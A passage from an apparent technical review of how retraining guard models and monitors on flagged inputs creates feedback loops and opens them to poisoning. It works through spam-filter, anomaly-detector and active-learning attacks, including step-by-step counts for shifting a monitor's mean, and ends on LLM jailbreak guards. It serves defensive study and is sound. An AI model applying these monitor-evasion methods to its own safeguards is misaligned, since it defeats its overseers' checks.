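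Disagreement between decision-makers can also help. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges to compare human decisions with a model's predictions, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-Makers*, by Chen and colleagues, uses such differences to train classifiers. A single monitor provides no such disagreement, but a company could create some by applying different thresholds to randomly chosen users. To avoid inconveniencing people, it would have to send the extra flagged inputs for review rather than block them.

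### An urn model of runaway loops

The worked example covers one round. Over many rounds, what people have already found may determine where they look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. The model was designed for police patrols in two neighbourhoods, but it can also describe a reviewer who has two queues of chatbot messages and time to check only one each day.

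Suppose the urn starts with one red ball for the invoice queue and one black ball for the refund queue. Each morning the reviewer draws a ball, checks the matching queue and puts the ball back. If she finds abuse, she adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose for simplicity that every check finds abuse, so the queues are equally bad. The reviewer draws red on the first day with probability 1/2. If she does, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so her chance of drawing red again is 2/3, and after a second red it is 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and the chance of three blacks is the same. After three days, the chance that one queue has four of the five balls is 1/2, even though the queues do not differ.

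More checking doesn't reliably correct the imbalance. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. With one of each, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With ten of each, the final share usually falls between about 28% and 72%. Starting with more data therefore narrows the range, but the reviewer may still never learn that the queues are equal.

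The result is more extreme if the queues differ even slightly in how often checks find something. Ensign and colleagues show that when checks find something 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the second area eventually gets all the attention. When the balls are evenly split, the second area receives 11 of every 21 new ones, or 52%. Once it has 60% of the balls, it receives 62% of the new ones, so its share tends to keep rising.

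That result describes the long run, and the the time it takes to get there varies enormously. In a rough calculation that ignores chance, with find rates of 10% and 11%, the smaller pile has to grow about a thousandfold before the larger one makes up two thirds of the urn. With rates of 10% and 90%, like the monitor's catch rates for the two harms, the larger pile reaches 90% of the urn by the time the smaller one has grown by a third. A runaway loop is therefore a more practical concern when a company is far better at finding one kind of abuse than another.

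User reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not anyone checks the queue. Suppose the true rates of abuse in two queues are 10% and 30%, and the reviewer gives equal weight to user reports and the abuse she finds herself. The first queue should get 25% of her attention, but under Ensign and colleagues' formula it gets about 18%. This assumes that users report abuse at its true rate in both queues, which companies can't rely on.

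Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to leave some of the finds out of the urn. If the reviewer checks the invoice queue 90% of the time, she leaves out 90% of the abuse she finds there and 10% of what she finds in the refund queue. The extra attention and the extra discarding cancel out, and the urn's proportions move towards the true rates.

The runaway result assumes that past finds determine where people look and that places where nobody looks produce no finds. A flag-driven cycle meets both assumptions when a company assigns its reviewers according to past catches. The urn model describes the monitor less well, because the monitor scores every message and can still flag abuse in a neglected queue. A classifier can also apply what it learned about one topic to another, which the urn cannot do because it only keeps counts. Discarding finds works only if reviewers sometimes look in the neglected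 place, and it cannot produce a label for a jailbreak that always scores below the monitor's threshold.

### When repeated retraining settles

The urn model treats the amount of abuse in each queue as fixed, but users and attackers react to a deployed model. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

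They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears while that model is in use. In each round, engineers choose the θ that best fits the data the previous version gave rise to. If a round leaves the parameters unchanged, the model is performatively stable, and further retraining makes no difference. Three constants determine whether the process is guaranteed to get there:

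- **Sensitivity, ε,** limits how far the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness, β,** limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce.
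- **Strong convexity, γ,** is the minimum curvature of the loss. With a high γ, the loss is shaped like a steep bowl, so a small change in the data moves its lowest point only slightly.

Retraining settles on a single stable model if ε is below γ/β. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that no faster rate can be guaranteed without stricter assumptions.

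Suppose 100 abusive messages a day would reach the toll company's chatbot whatever its guard did. The company forecasts the daily number and makes the guard stricter when the forecast is higher. Some blocked users then rephrase and try again, so every message in the forecast leads to ε additional ones. If θ(t) is the forecast in round t, the next one is

θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t),

where μ is 100. The company judges its forecasts by squared error, for which β equals γ, so the process settles if ε is below 1.

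With ε = 0.5, the first four forecasts are 100, 150, 175 and 187.5, and later ones approach μ/(1 − ε) = 200. With ε = 1.2, the first four are 100, 220, 364 and 537, and the tenth is about 2,600. The formula puts no limit on this growth, although in practice something would interrupt it, perhaps users giving up.

A stable model can still be harmful. When the forecast reaches 200, it is exactly right every day, so the company sees no error to correct, even though half of the abusive messages are now reactions to the guard. Perdomo and colleagues also define a performatively optimal model, which has the lowest possible loss on the data that results from deploying it, and they give conditions under which it lies close to the stable one. The two coincide in the toll example, but this doesn't help the company because the loss measures only forecasting error, not how much abuse arrives.

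Retraining can fail to settle when outcomes react suddenly to the model's predictions. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 1/2 and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Attackers with two tricks could cause something similar by always using the one that the latest guard had not trained on. In the numerical example, if engineers instead train on every outcome so far, the prediction swings less each time and approaches 1/2, the best available value.

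Perdomo and colleagues also used 18,357 credit records to simulate a lender whose applicants could change three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. Only the smallest value they tried, 0.01, met the theorem's condition. The condition guarantees settling even in the worst case, so a system that fails it may still settle.

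A flag-driven cycle is unlikely to meet the theorem's assumptions. Neural networks generally don't have a strongly convex loss. The theorem also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, regardless of when or how often a company deploys it. Attackers remember and share their tricks, so a guard redeployed after a year would face different attacks than it did the first time.

One could apply the theorem to the flagged inputs by treating them as the data that each version produces. Even if the process did settle, stability would mean only that the monitor already fits the inputs it flags. The monitor in the worked example could be stable in this sense and still miss 90% of the new harm.

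### Training on a model's own labels

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, calculate how far self-training can amplify a bias. In each round of their setup, the training set gains m examples labelled by humans and k labelled by the current model. They measure bias with a simple statistic, such as the share of photos the model tags as showing women.

If training never produces a model whose bias exceeds that of its training data by more than δ, and people supply m of every m + k new labels, then the total amplification is at most δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds of retraining follow. This limit is 2δ when people supply half the new labels and 5δ when they supply a fifth.

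The formula follows from the mix of human and model labels. Suppose the model's excess bias settles at b after many rounds. Human-labelled examples have no excess bias, so the excess in the new data is b × k/(m + k). Training can add up to δ, so b is at most b × k/(m + k) + δ. Solving for b gives the limit, δ(m + k)/m. The human labels pull the model back towards the original data in every round, and without them (m = 0) there is no finite limit.

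The value of δ depends on how the model chooses a label when it is uncertain. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photos of female healthcare workers in which nothing reveals whether the person is a nurse or a doctor, though two thirds are nurses. A model that always picks the most likely label labels them all "nurse", which raises the share of "nurse" labels in the next dataset. A model that labels a random two thirds of the photos "nurse" gets more individual labels wrong but preserves the overall ratio.

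Their experiments mostly fit this account. One image classifier was trained on a dataset in which half the pictures showed dogs. It drifted upwards by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Its accuracy improved over the same 90 rounds because the dataset was growing, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have seen no sign of the drift.

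A model that identified people's roles in photos did much worse. For activities in which about 70% of the people in the dataset were women, its first version already labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds of retraining, the figure was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. The larger share of human labels made little difference because the initial error was so large that the theoretical limit was above 100%.

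The researchers also retrained GPT-2 on its own sentence completions. When the model generated text by searching for the most probable completion, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it sampled at random from likely words, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The growth with the search method exceeded the predicted limit, probably because that method did not satisfy the assumption about δ.

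A guard model that marks every input scoring above a threshold as harmful resembles the model that tags every uncertain photo as a nurse. In the worked example, it marks 1.73% of the traffic as harmful when the true figure is 1%, and this gap of 0.73 percentage points can serve as an estimate of δ. Suppose the company has people label a random 50,000 inputs from all traffic and lets the guard label the other 950,000. The multiplier is then 20, so the gap could grow to at most about 15 points. The actual gap may be much smaller, since the dog experiment stayed well below its own upper bound.

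Taori and Hashimoto's limit holds only if the human-labelled examples are a random sample of the original traffic and the mix of inputs never changes. If people review only flagged inputs, the first condition fails however many they read, because they never label the inputs the guard wrongly passed. The second condition fails when attackers change their methods. The result therefore gives no guarantee for retraining on flagged inputs unless the company also audits a random sample of traffic and that traffic stays fairly steady.

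### Errors that become the recorded truth

A wrong prediction can also change the outcome that people later record as the correct label. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in hospitals. A model may wrongly predict that an intensive care patient is dying, and doctors may respond by moving the patient to palliative care. If the patient then dies, the prediction looks correct in the record, and the next version of the model learns from that record.

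*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the same researchers, measured the effect in simulations. They trained models on about 31,000 hospital records to predict death within 48 hours, and updated them every simulated year from 1999 to 2019. Whenever a model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation changed the record to a death. The models got worse at ranking patients by their true risk, although they could look stable or even improve when judged by the corrupted records.

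The false positive rate strongly affected the results. The researchers first set the threshold by maximising the F1 score, a common method that balances missed cases against false alarms. This gave a false positive rate of 19%. A stricter threshold with a rate of 9% had a slightly lower score at the start but gave better results on average after 2002. At a rate of 20%, large neural networks deteriorated much faster than a simple statistical model because they could fit the false labels more closely.

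Correcting errors worked better than lowering the false positive rate. When corrections kept half of its errors out of the records, a model with a 20% false positive rate held up better than one with a 10% rate and no corrections, even though both produced about the same number of false labels at first. The researchers attribute this to random corrections removing all kinds of errors, whereas a stricter threshold removes only the borderline ones and leaves those made with high confidence.

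Another experiment compared update schedules on income data. Frequent updates did no significant extra harm when the training set kept all the older data. They did considerably more harm when each update used a sliding window that dropped older examples, because false labels then made up a growing share of the training set. A company that retrains its guard every few hours therefore has good reason to keep older examples with trustworthy labels.

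I.M. Matters (2023), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reports on a separate study in which updated hospital models did worse than the originals in every scenario. The researchers recommend recording how and when predictions influence doctors' decisions, because most proposed remedies need this information. The equivalent for a guard model would be to record whether each label came from a person or the guard.

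The hospital simulations by Adam and colleagues mostly assume that every false positive becomes a false label, which is also true of self-training. Only one type of error corrupts the data in those simulations, but self-training also labels missed harms as harmless whenever the company trains on unflagged inputs. If people review the flags, the share of false positives that become false labels falls to the reviewers' error rate, which was 10% in the worked example.

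A wrong label is easier to correct on a blocked message than on a hospital record, because blocking a message doesn't change whether it is harmful. If the company has kept the text, a reviewer can still read it and see that the customer meant no harm. But nobody can find out whether a patient who died in palliative care would have survived with treatment.

Automatic clean-up is a weak substitute for such a review. Adam and colleagues tested three methods for finding false labels in the training data. On credit data, none did better than chance at finding the labels that the model had corrupted. On the hospital data, the most effective defence was to discard every new example that the model had predicted to be positive. A company that adopted this rule for its monitor would discard every input the monitor flagged.

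## Poisoning experiments on spam filters, intrusion detectors and active learners

The mathematical models above mostly describe data that is corrupted unintentionally. Security researchers have studied deliberate corruption since at least 2006, using programs that learned to recognise computer worms, spam and unusual network traffic. They wrote the poisoned examples themselves, so they could test a model before and after it trained on them.

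### Spam that makes a filter block honest mail

In a 2008 study, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter that then had more than 700,000 downloads. The filter scores each word by how often it appears in past spam and legitimate mail. It combines the scores of the most telling words in a new email to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure.

In the researchers' scenario, an organisation regularly retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but cannot choose the headers. Every attack email is correctly labelled "spam", so the attacker doesn't need wrong labels, unlike the spammers who had to file false reports to attack Gmail.

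The attack emails contain a huge number of ordinary words. Once the filter has learned from these emails, it counts those words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate mail that contains them. The attacker hopes people will get fed up and switch the filter off.

A few emails can do this because most words are rare. Suppose a filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 2 of the spam emails and 20 of the legitimate ones. Leaving aside a correction that SpamBayes makes for rare words, the spam score of "invoice" is 2/(2 + 20), or 9%. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word to the spam raises its score to 83%. The score of a word that already appears in a large share of both kinds of email would move by only a point or two.

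Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails based on real mail from the energy company Enron. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an attack using the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

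The 1% figure understates the attacker's share of the training text because the attack emails were very long. At a poisoning rate of 2%, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set, so at 1% they still made up about three quarters of all the words in the data. A cap on message length would have weakened this version of the attack considerably.

A more focused attack tries to block one email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use, including the competitor's name and products. The prankster who sends the toll company jailbreaks about invoice disputes uses much the same method. The researchers tried this attack on 20 target emails, starting from a clean inbox of 5,000 messages. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30% of the target's words correctly, the filter changed its classification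 of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed correctly, it misclassified 32%.

### Rejecting examples that do harm

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which checks each new email before the filter learns from it. They trained one small filter with the email and one without, compared the two on stored messages, and discarded the email if it caused too many extra errors.

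The researchers averaged each email's effect over five random draws of 20 training messages and 50 test messages. Training on an email full of dictionary words reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, whereas ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between those numbers rejected every dictionary email and none of the 120 ordinary spam emails.

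The defence could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A focused attack damages the filter's handling of an email that has not arrived, so testing the filter on the stored messages may not reveal any harm. The toll company could improve its chances by storing many genuine invoice questions, but it would have to guess which topic an attacker would choose.

The method also needs trustworthy messages to test against. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, point out that rejecting harmful examples works when a clean training set exists and poison arrives later, but is much harder when the data may already contain poison and nobody can identify a clean part. A company that has retrained on flagged inputs for a year could be in that position unless it set some data aside at the start.

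Nelson and colleagues' other defence resets the filter's thresholds after each round of training, because a dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. Under attack, the adjusted filter never classified legitimate mail as spam. But even at a poisoning rate of 1%, it labelled nearly all the real spam "unsure", so users would still have had to sort it themselves.

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017) think the original filter was too easy a target, as they explain in *Adversarial Learning*. Emails stuffed with dictionary words look strange even beside other spam, so a system with an "unknown" category could keep them out of the spam examples. They also suggest modelling spam as several groups and adding a new group when unfamiliar messages arrive. The attack emails would then corrupt only their own group, which the system could later delete. The suggestion is plausible,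 but they did not test it on spam.

### Attacks through the suspicious pile

Generating worm signatures is closer to retraining on flagged inputs, because the generator learns from traffic that another program has marked as suspicious. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. The generator looks for byte patterns that the suspicious connections share and turns them into a signature, a rule for recognising the worm.

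The designers of these systems knew that some harmless connections would be classed as suspicious, and they built the learning methods to cope with such noise. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) sent harmless connections designed to look suspicious, which a generator called Polygraph then treated as examples of the worm. This could prevent it from producing an accurate signature. Deliberate noise is more harmful than accidental noise because an attacker can give every fake connection the features that will mislead the generator most.

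Chung and Mok attacked another generator, Autograph, to make it block honest users. According to Nelson and colleagues, a computer first misbehaves enough for Autograph to mark it as suspicious. It then sends traffic that resembles legitimate traffic, and Autograph writes rules that block the legitimate traffic too. Someone could try this on the toll company by deliberately triggering the guard with messages that otherwise read like ordinary billing questions.

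Perdisci and colleagues' attack depends on false positives, so a more accurate first check would weaken it. Human reviewers could also remove the harmless connections. Neither remedy would stop a method that Newsome, Karp and Song proposed in the same year, in which the attacker adds irrelevant features to real worms. These worms are correctly labelled, but the generator may learn to block harmless traffic that shares the added features. Nelson and colleagues note that the three researchers analysed this method but did not test it on a real system.

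### Poisoning a network monitor gradually

To corrupt a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs, an attacker has to avoid being flagged, since the aim is to make abnormal traffic look normal.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested this with traffic records from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites. The monitor used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns behind most of the variation in a dataset. Every five minutes, it described the traffic as a mixture of four such patterns and flagged the measurement if the mixture left too much of the traffic unexplained.

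The attacker controls one site and plans a denial-of-service attack that floods a route with traffic. During the week before, they add junk traffic to that route in irregular amounts. The retrained monitor then treats large swings on the route as normal.

On clean data, the monitor missed 4% of the floods. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the route doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker instead increased the traffic gradually, by 5% a week for three weeks (about 16% altogether), the monitor missed 50% of the floods. Each retraining treated the latest increase as normal traffic, so the monitor compared the next increase with a baseline that the attacker had already raised.

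Using more than four patterns did not protect the monitor. The researchers planned to try versions of the method that were less sensitive to extreme values, and they later developed a defence in *Antidote* (2009).

### How far an attacker can move a running mean

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how quickly gradual poisoning can work against a simpler monitor, which represents each input as a point and keeps a running mean, c, of the points it has accepted. It flags any new point farther than a distance r from c. AdaptiveGuard, the guard in the Transurban project, uses a similar test.

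The attacker wants the monitor to accept a point that currently lies outside the boundary. In the worst case, they know c and r at all times and send all the traffic. Their best strategy is to keep sending points on the boundary, at distance r from the current mean in the direction of the target. The monitor accepts each one, and the mean moves towards the target.

Suppose the monitor started with n points and keeps every point it accepts. When the k-th attack point arrives, the mean covers n + k points, so the new one moves it by r/(n + k). After T attack points, the total shift is

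r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + T)] ≈ r ln(1 + T/n).

The approximation comes from replacing the sum with the area under the curve 1/x between n and n + T. Each attack point moves the mean less than the one before, because the mean already includes more points. To move the mean by D times the radius, the attacker needs about n(e^D − 1) points.

A monitor that never forgets adapts slowly to honest changes as well, so engineers often use a fixed learning rate:

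new c = c + (x − c)/n.

Here x is the latest point. Each boundary point now moves the mean by r/n, no matter how many came before, so T of them move it by rT/n. The attacker needs only nD points to shift it by rD. For n = 1,000 and a shift of 3r, that is 3,000 points, compared with about 19,000 for the monitor that keeps every point.

| Shift the attacker needs | Attack points if the monitor keeps all data (n = 1,000) | Attack points at a fixed rate of 1/1,000 | Minimum share of traffic at a fixed rate |
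|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | about 197 | 180 | 15% |
| r | about 1,720 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3r | about 19,100 | 3,000 | 75% |
| 10r | about 22 million | 10,000 | 91% |

The middle columns show results for an attacker who sends all the traffic. They support the advice from the hospital simulations to keep older data, but mainly as a defense against large shifts. For a shift of 0.18r, the attacker needs only 17 extra points if the defender keeps all the data.

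Small shifts were enough in Kloft and Laskov's tests on real web requests. All 20 types of exploit they used (requests that take advantage of a software flaw) lay within 0.18r of the boundary. An attacker who controlled all the traffic had to replace at most 35% of the monitor's 250 training points, or about 88, for any of the exploits.

The monitor in that test made room for each new point by deleting the most similar old one. In simulations, the mean still moved at a steady rate, even though this rule preserves variety in the data. It moved faster when the points had more dimensions.

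### When honest users send most of the traffic

Honest traffic pulls the mean back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the incoming points, and assume that the honest points still average out at the original centre. If the mean has already moved by D radii, an attack point pushes it another 1/n radii, while an honest point brings it back by D/n on average. The expected change per point is therefore

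[ν − (1 − ν)D]/n.

This falls to zero when D = ν/(1 − ν), and on average the attacker can move the mean no farther, however long they continue. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the mean by about 0.05r, and moving it by 3r would take 75%.

For the 20 exploits, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need to control between about 5% and 15% of the traffic. They then simulated one of the harder cases, for which the formula gives 15.2%. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

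The formula assumes that the monitor accepts all honest points. In practice, once the mean has moved far enough, some of them fall outside the boundary and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore have the operator stop the updates and restore a safe version if the false positive rate exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 0.5%, an attacker who sends 10% of the traffic can move the mean by at most 0.12r, compared with 0.11r under the simpler formula. The operator has to measure the false positive rate before training on new data, and they suggest holding the data back for perhaps 24 hours. Companies that retrain within hours of an attack have less time for this check.

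The key quantity in the formula is the attacker's share of the training data, which flagging raised from 0.5% to 30% in the toll company example. If the company kept a running mean, the attacker could move it by at most 0.005r if it included all messages, but by up to 0.43r if it included only flagged ones, which is more than twice what any of the 20 exploits needed. Real guards are more complicated than a running mean, but a larger share of the data would help the attacker there too.

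### Making the learner choose the poison

An active learner selects the examples it is least certain about and sends them for labeling, so an attacker can try to create examples that it will select. Researchers disagree about how much an attacker would need to know to do this.

Miller and colleagues criticise a 2014 attack, *Adversarial Active Learning*, for giving the attacker far too much information. The attacker knows the classifier exactly after every round of labelling, which Miller and colleagues consider realistic only if the classifier is public or the attacker is an insider. The attacker also knows the true relationship between inputs and labels, which even the engineers are only trying to estimate. The example has just two dimensions, and the attack seems to need a labeller who makes mistakes.

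Kloft and Laskov defend such assumptions with the cryptographic principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its workings secret. Both positions are reasonable. A worst-case attacker is useful for proving that a defence holds, but that attacker's success is weak evidence of how often real attackers would succeed.

The attack in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) requires much less knowledge of the target. Müller and Böttinger study a common way of training with less data, in which engineers take a large network that someone else has already trained, leave it unchanged, and train a small classifier on the features it extracts. The attacker knows which public network the engineers use, but not the classifier or the rule for choosing which inputs to label.

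The attacker adds images with small alterations that make the network produce almost identical features for all of them. People still see a bird or a horse and label each image correctly, so the classifier receives different labels for almost the same features. It remains highly uncertain about these images and keeps selecting more of them for labeling.

The researchers started with 20 clean examples and let the learner request 500 labels from a pool that contained 500 altered images. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, the altered images made up 1.3% of the pool. The learner chose all 500, so they became 96% of its training set. Accuracy fell from 43% to 27%.

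On another image collection, STL-10, accuracy dropped from 86% to about 35% with a one-layer classifier, but only from 84% to 70% with a two-layer one. The learner still picked 86% of the altered images in the two-layer case, so the selection rule was easy to manipulate with both classifiers, even though the damage differed greatly.

In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the selection rule to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Their learner already works well on its original data and is adapting to new, distorted images. It can request labels for 10% of the pool. The attacker adds correctly labelled images that contain the pattern, adjusted to make the model unsure about them.

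When 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 pool was poisoned, random selection picked about 9% of the poisoned images, while a standard uncertainty rule picked 89%. Under that rule, poisoned images made up about 4.5% of the newly labelled data. The backdoor worked on 30% to 48% of test images under the three uncertainty rules, compared with 16% under random selection. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so a routine accuracy test would not have exposed the attack.

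Zhi and colleagues' headline success rate of up to 94% comes from photos of house numbers at a poisoning rate of 1%. The backdoor already worked 75% to 84% of the time there under random selection, so the selection rule accounts for only a small part of the result. A different kind of hidden pattern never succeeded more than about 10% of the time on the same photos, which is chance level for ten digits.

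These attacks also required access to the model's parameters. When the researchers prepared the poisoned images using a different model, the learner selected them about as often as random selection would, and the backdoor lost its advantage. Two models with similar accuracy can be uncertain about different images, so outsiders would find this attack much harder against a company that keeps its monitor private.

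### Choosing some examples another way

The obvious defense against an attacker who can predict which examples the learner will choose is to make the choice less predictable. Miller and colleagues tested this defense against their own version of the 2014 attack. As in the original, the attacker knows the current classifier and all the data, but the labels contain no deliberate mistakes. In each round, the attacker adds one example that the classifier is very unsure about and that will teach it as little as possible.

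The first experiment used two overlapping clouds of artificial points. A learner that always chose the most uncertain example did worse for about the first 15 labels, then recovered. Once its boundary was nearly right, further examples close to the boundary could even help. The attack delayed learning much more when the task was to tell handwritten fives from sixes, which involves 784 pixels instead of two coordinates.

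In the mixed strategy, the learner chooses examples by uncertainty only some of the time. Otherwise it follows an alternative rule, picking either the example expected to improve its predictions most or one at random. When it used the alternative rule 75% of the time, its error on the digits fell quickly and steadily despite the attack. Without an attack, the different mixtures performed about equally well, so the protection had little effect on normal performance.

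Neither alternative worked as well alone. Purely random selection coped with the attack but learned less efficiently when there was no attack. Always choosing the example with the highest expected benefit led to fast learning at first, but it selected too many examples from one class and ended with a worse decision boundary.

The evidence is encouraging but limited to ten trials on each of two small tasks. Zhi and colleagues also suggest randomising or combining selection rules to defend against their attack, but they did not test this. A company that trains on flagged inputs could apply the idea by drawing part of its training data from a random audit. An attacker's inputs could still appear in that part, but only in proportion to their share of the traffic.

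### Human reviewers and larger models

Many companies have people review at least some training data, but these experiments largely leave out human reviewers. Nelson and colleagues explicitly ignore the possibility that someone might inspect the training emails and remove the attacks. The active-learning studies use stored labels or a program instead of a human labeller.

A reviewer would probably notice an email containing tens of thousands of unrelated words. Some of the attack images in Miller and colleagues' digit test were blends of a five and a six. A person could have rejected these images, but the program that supplied the labels had to choose one digit. Müller and Böttinger's altered photos would be harder to catch, because the published examples look almost identical to the originals.

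Careful labelling does not help when the attacker's examples have the correct labels. A reviewer at the toll company would rightly mark each of the prankster's messages as a jailbreak, and the guard could still learn to associate invoice disputes with abuse. The reviewer would have to compare many messages to notice that they share a topic or come from related accounts.

The models were also tiny by current standards. SpamBayes keeps scores for individual words, Miller and colleagues' classifier separates two classes with a straight boundary, and Zhi and colleagues used small image networks. A guard built from a language model has already learned a lot about invoices before it is retrained on the prankster's messages, so a few dozen examples might influence it less. But a larger model can also fit bad examples more closely, as the large neural networks did in the hospital simulations.

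Müller and Böttinger's results suggest that the effect of poisoning also depends on which parts of the model are retrained. When they retrained the large feature-extracting network together with the classifier, the poisoning had no effect. Retraining both required far more labelled data and computing power than training the classifier alone. A company that saves money by training only a small classifier on top of an unchanged language model would not get this protection.

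## Experiments on language models retrained on caught attacks and user feedback

A guard built from a language model can learn to detect a new kind of attack from very few examples. This lets a company react quickly, but an attacker may also need only a few examples to do damage.

### Blocking a jailbreak after seeing it once

Peng and colleagues measured how well a company could block a type of jailbreak after seeing a single example. They attacked three assistant models with six known jailbreak methods while Meta's Llama Guard 2 screened the messages. For each method, a language model wrote 1,000 variants of the observed attack. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and on harmless questions from real ChatGPT users.

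Afterwards, the success rate of new attacks using the same six methods fell by a factor of more than 240. The researchers also tried altered versions of each method that the guard had not trained on. For example, one observed attack hid its request in a simple letter-shifting code, and the altered version used Morse code instead. The success rate of the altered attacks fell by a factor of more than 15.

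Much of this improvement came from the variants. When the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the observed attacks, an average of 12% of attacks still succeeded, across both familiar and altered kinds. With 1,000 variants per method, about 1.3% did. The quality of the variants also mattered. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write them cut the success rate by about 40%, although results did not improve steadily with model size in between.

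Another defence, which needs fewer resources, has a language model write text-matching rules instead of retraining the guard. It also worked well against the familiar attacks, but did much worse against the altered ones.

The retrained guard blocked only slightly more harmless questions than before, partly because the researchers adjusted its threshold to keep the original rate, and partly because the harmless training and test questions came from the same collection. A toll company's customers write differently from ChatGPT users, so a guard trained on the public collection might block more of their harmless questions.

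Peng and colleagues do not recommend relying on this method alone when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage, because the first attack has to succeed before anyone can learn from it. They also warn that attackers who know how the system works might design attacks to exploit it.

### A guard that updates itself on unfamiliar messages

In Peng and colleagues' tests, the defender already knew which messages were attacks. AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues developed with Transurban, has to find them by flagging messages that look unlike its training data. The researchers tested it on just over 1,000 jailbreaks of ten kinds and 954 ordinary prompts in plain English. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of its flags were correct, for a combined (F1) score of 96.1%.

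The share of correct flags would be far lower in real traffic, because more than half of the test messages were jailbreaks. The published figures imply about 33 mistaken flags among the 954 ordinary prompts, a rate of 3.5%. At that rate, the toll company would get about 350 mistaken flags a day from its 9,980 harmless messages, along with 19 correct flags from its 20 attacks. Only about 5% of the flags would be correct.

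Yang and colleagues next tested how quickly the guard adapted. They took a fresh copy for each kind of attack, trained it on one flagged jailbreak at a time, and tested it after each update on 50 others of the same kind. The copies reached their best results after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38). The larger Llama Guard 3 took a median of 4 updates (range 4 to 44). Both guards adapted more slowly to attacks translated into Zulu or encoded as strings of letters and digits.

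All the updates came from the 992 jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. The experiment therefore leaves out the 350 harmless messages a day that might enter the toll company's training data, as well as anything an attacker might plant there.

The researchers also trained one guard on all ten kinds of attack in turn. It blocked every test attack, but they tested each kind just after the guard had trained on it. The result does not show whether the guard could still stop the first kind after learning the tenth.

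The researchers checked whether the guard had forgotten its original task by retesting the separately updated copies on the 954 ordinary prompts (640 unsafe, 314 safe). AdaptiveGuard's median F1 score was 85%, compared with 80% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard after the same updates. AdaptiveGuard's score changed by at most 0.4 points during the updates, so it seems to have forgotten very little.

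But a guard that blocked everything would also get an F1 score of about 80% if the researchers calculated it for the unsafe prompts, as is common. It would catch all 640 unsafe prompts, and 67% of the prompts it blocked would be unsafe. When Yang and colleagues retrained all of AdaptiveGuard's parameters instead of a small part, it blocked every new attack and scored 80% on the ordinary prompts. A guard that had learned to block nearly everything would probably get the same results. The updates contained no harmless messages to discourage this, and the researchers do not report how many safe prompts each version blocked.

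### Poisoning the variants

In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) carried out the kind of attack that Peng and colleagues had warned about. Their attacker can submit jailbreaks but cannot change labels or the harmless training data. The defender uses the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 and has versions of Google's Gemini write the variants.

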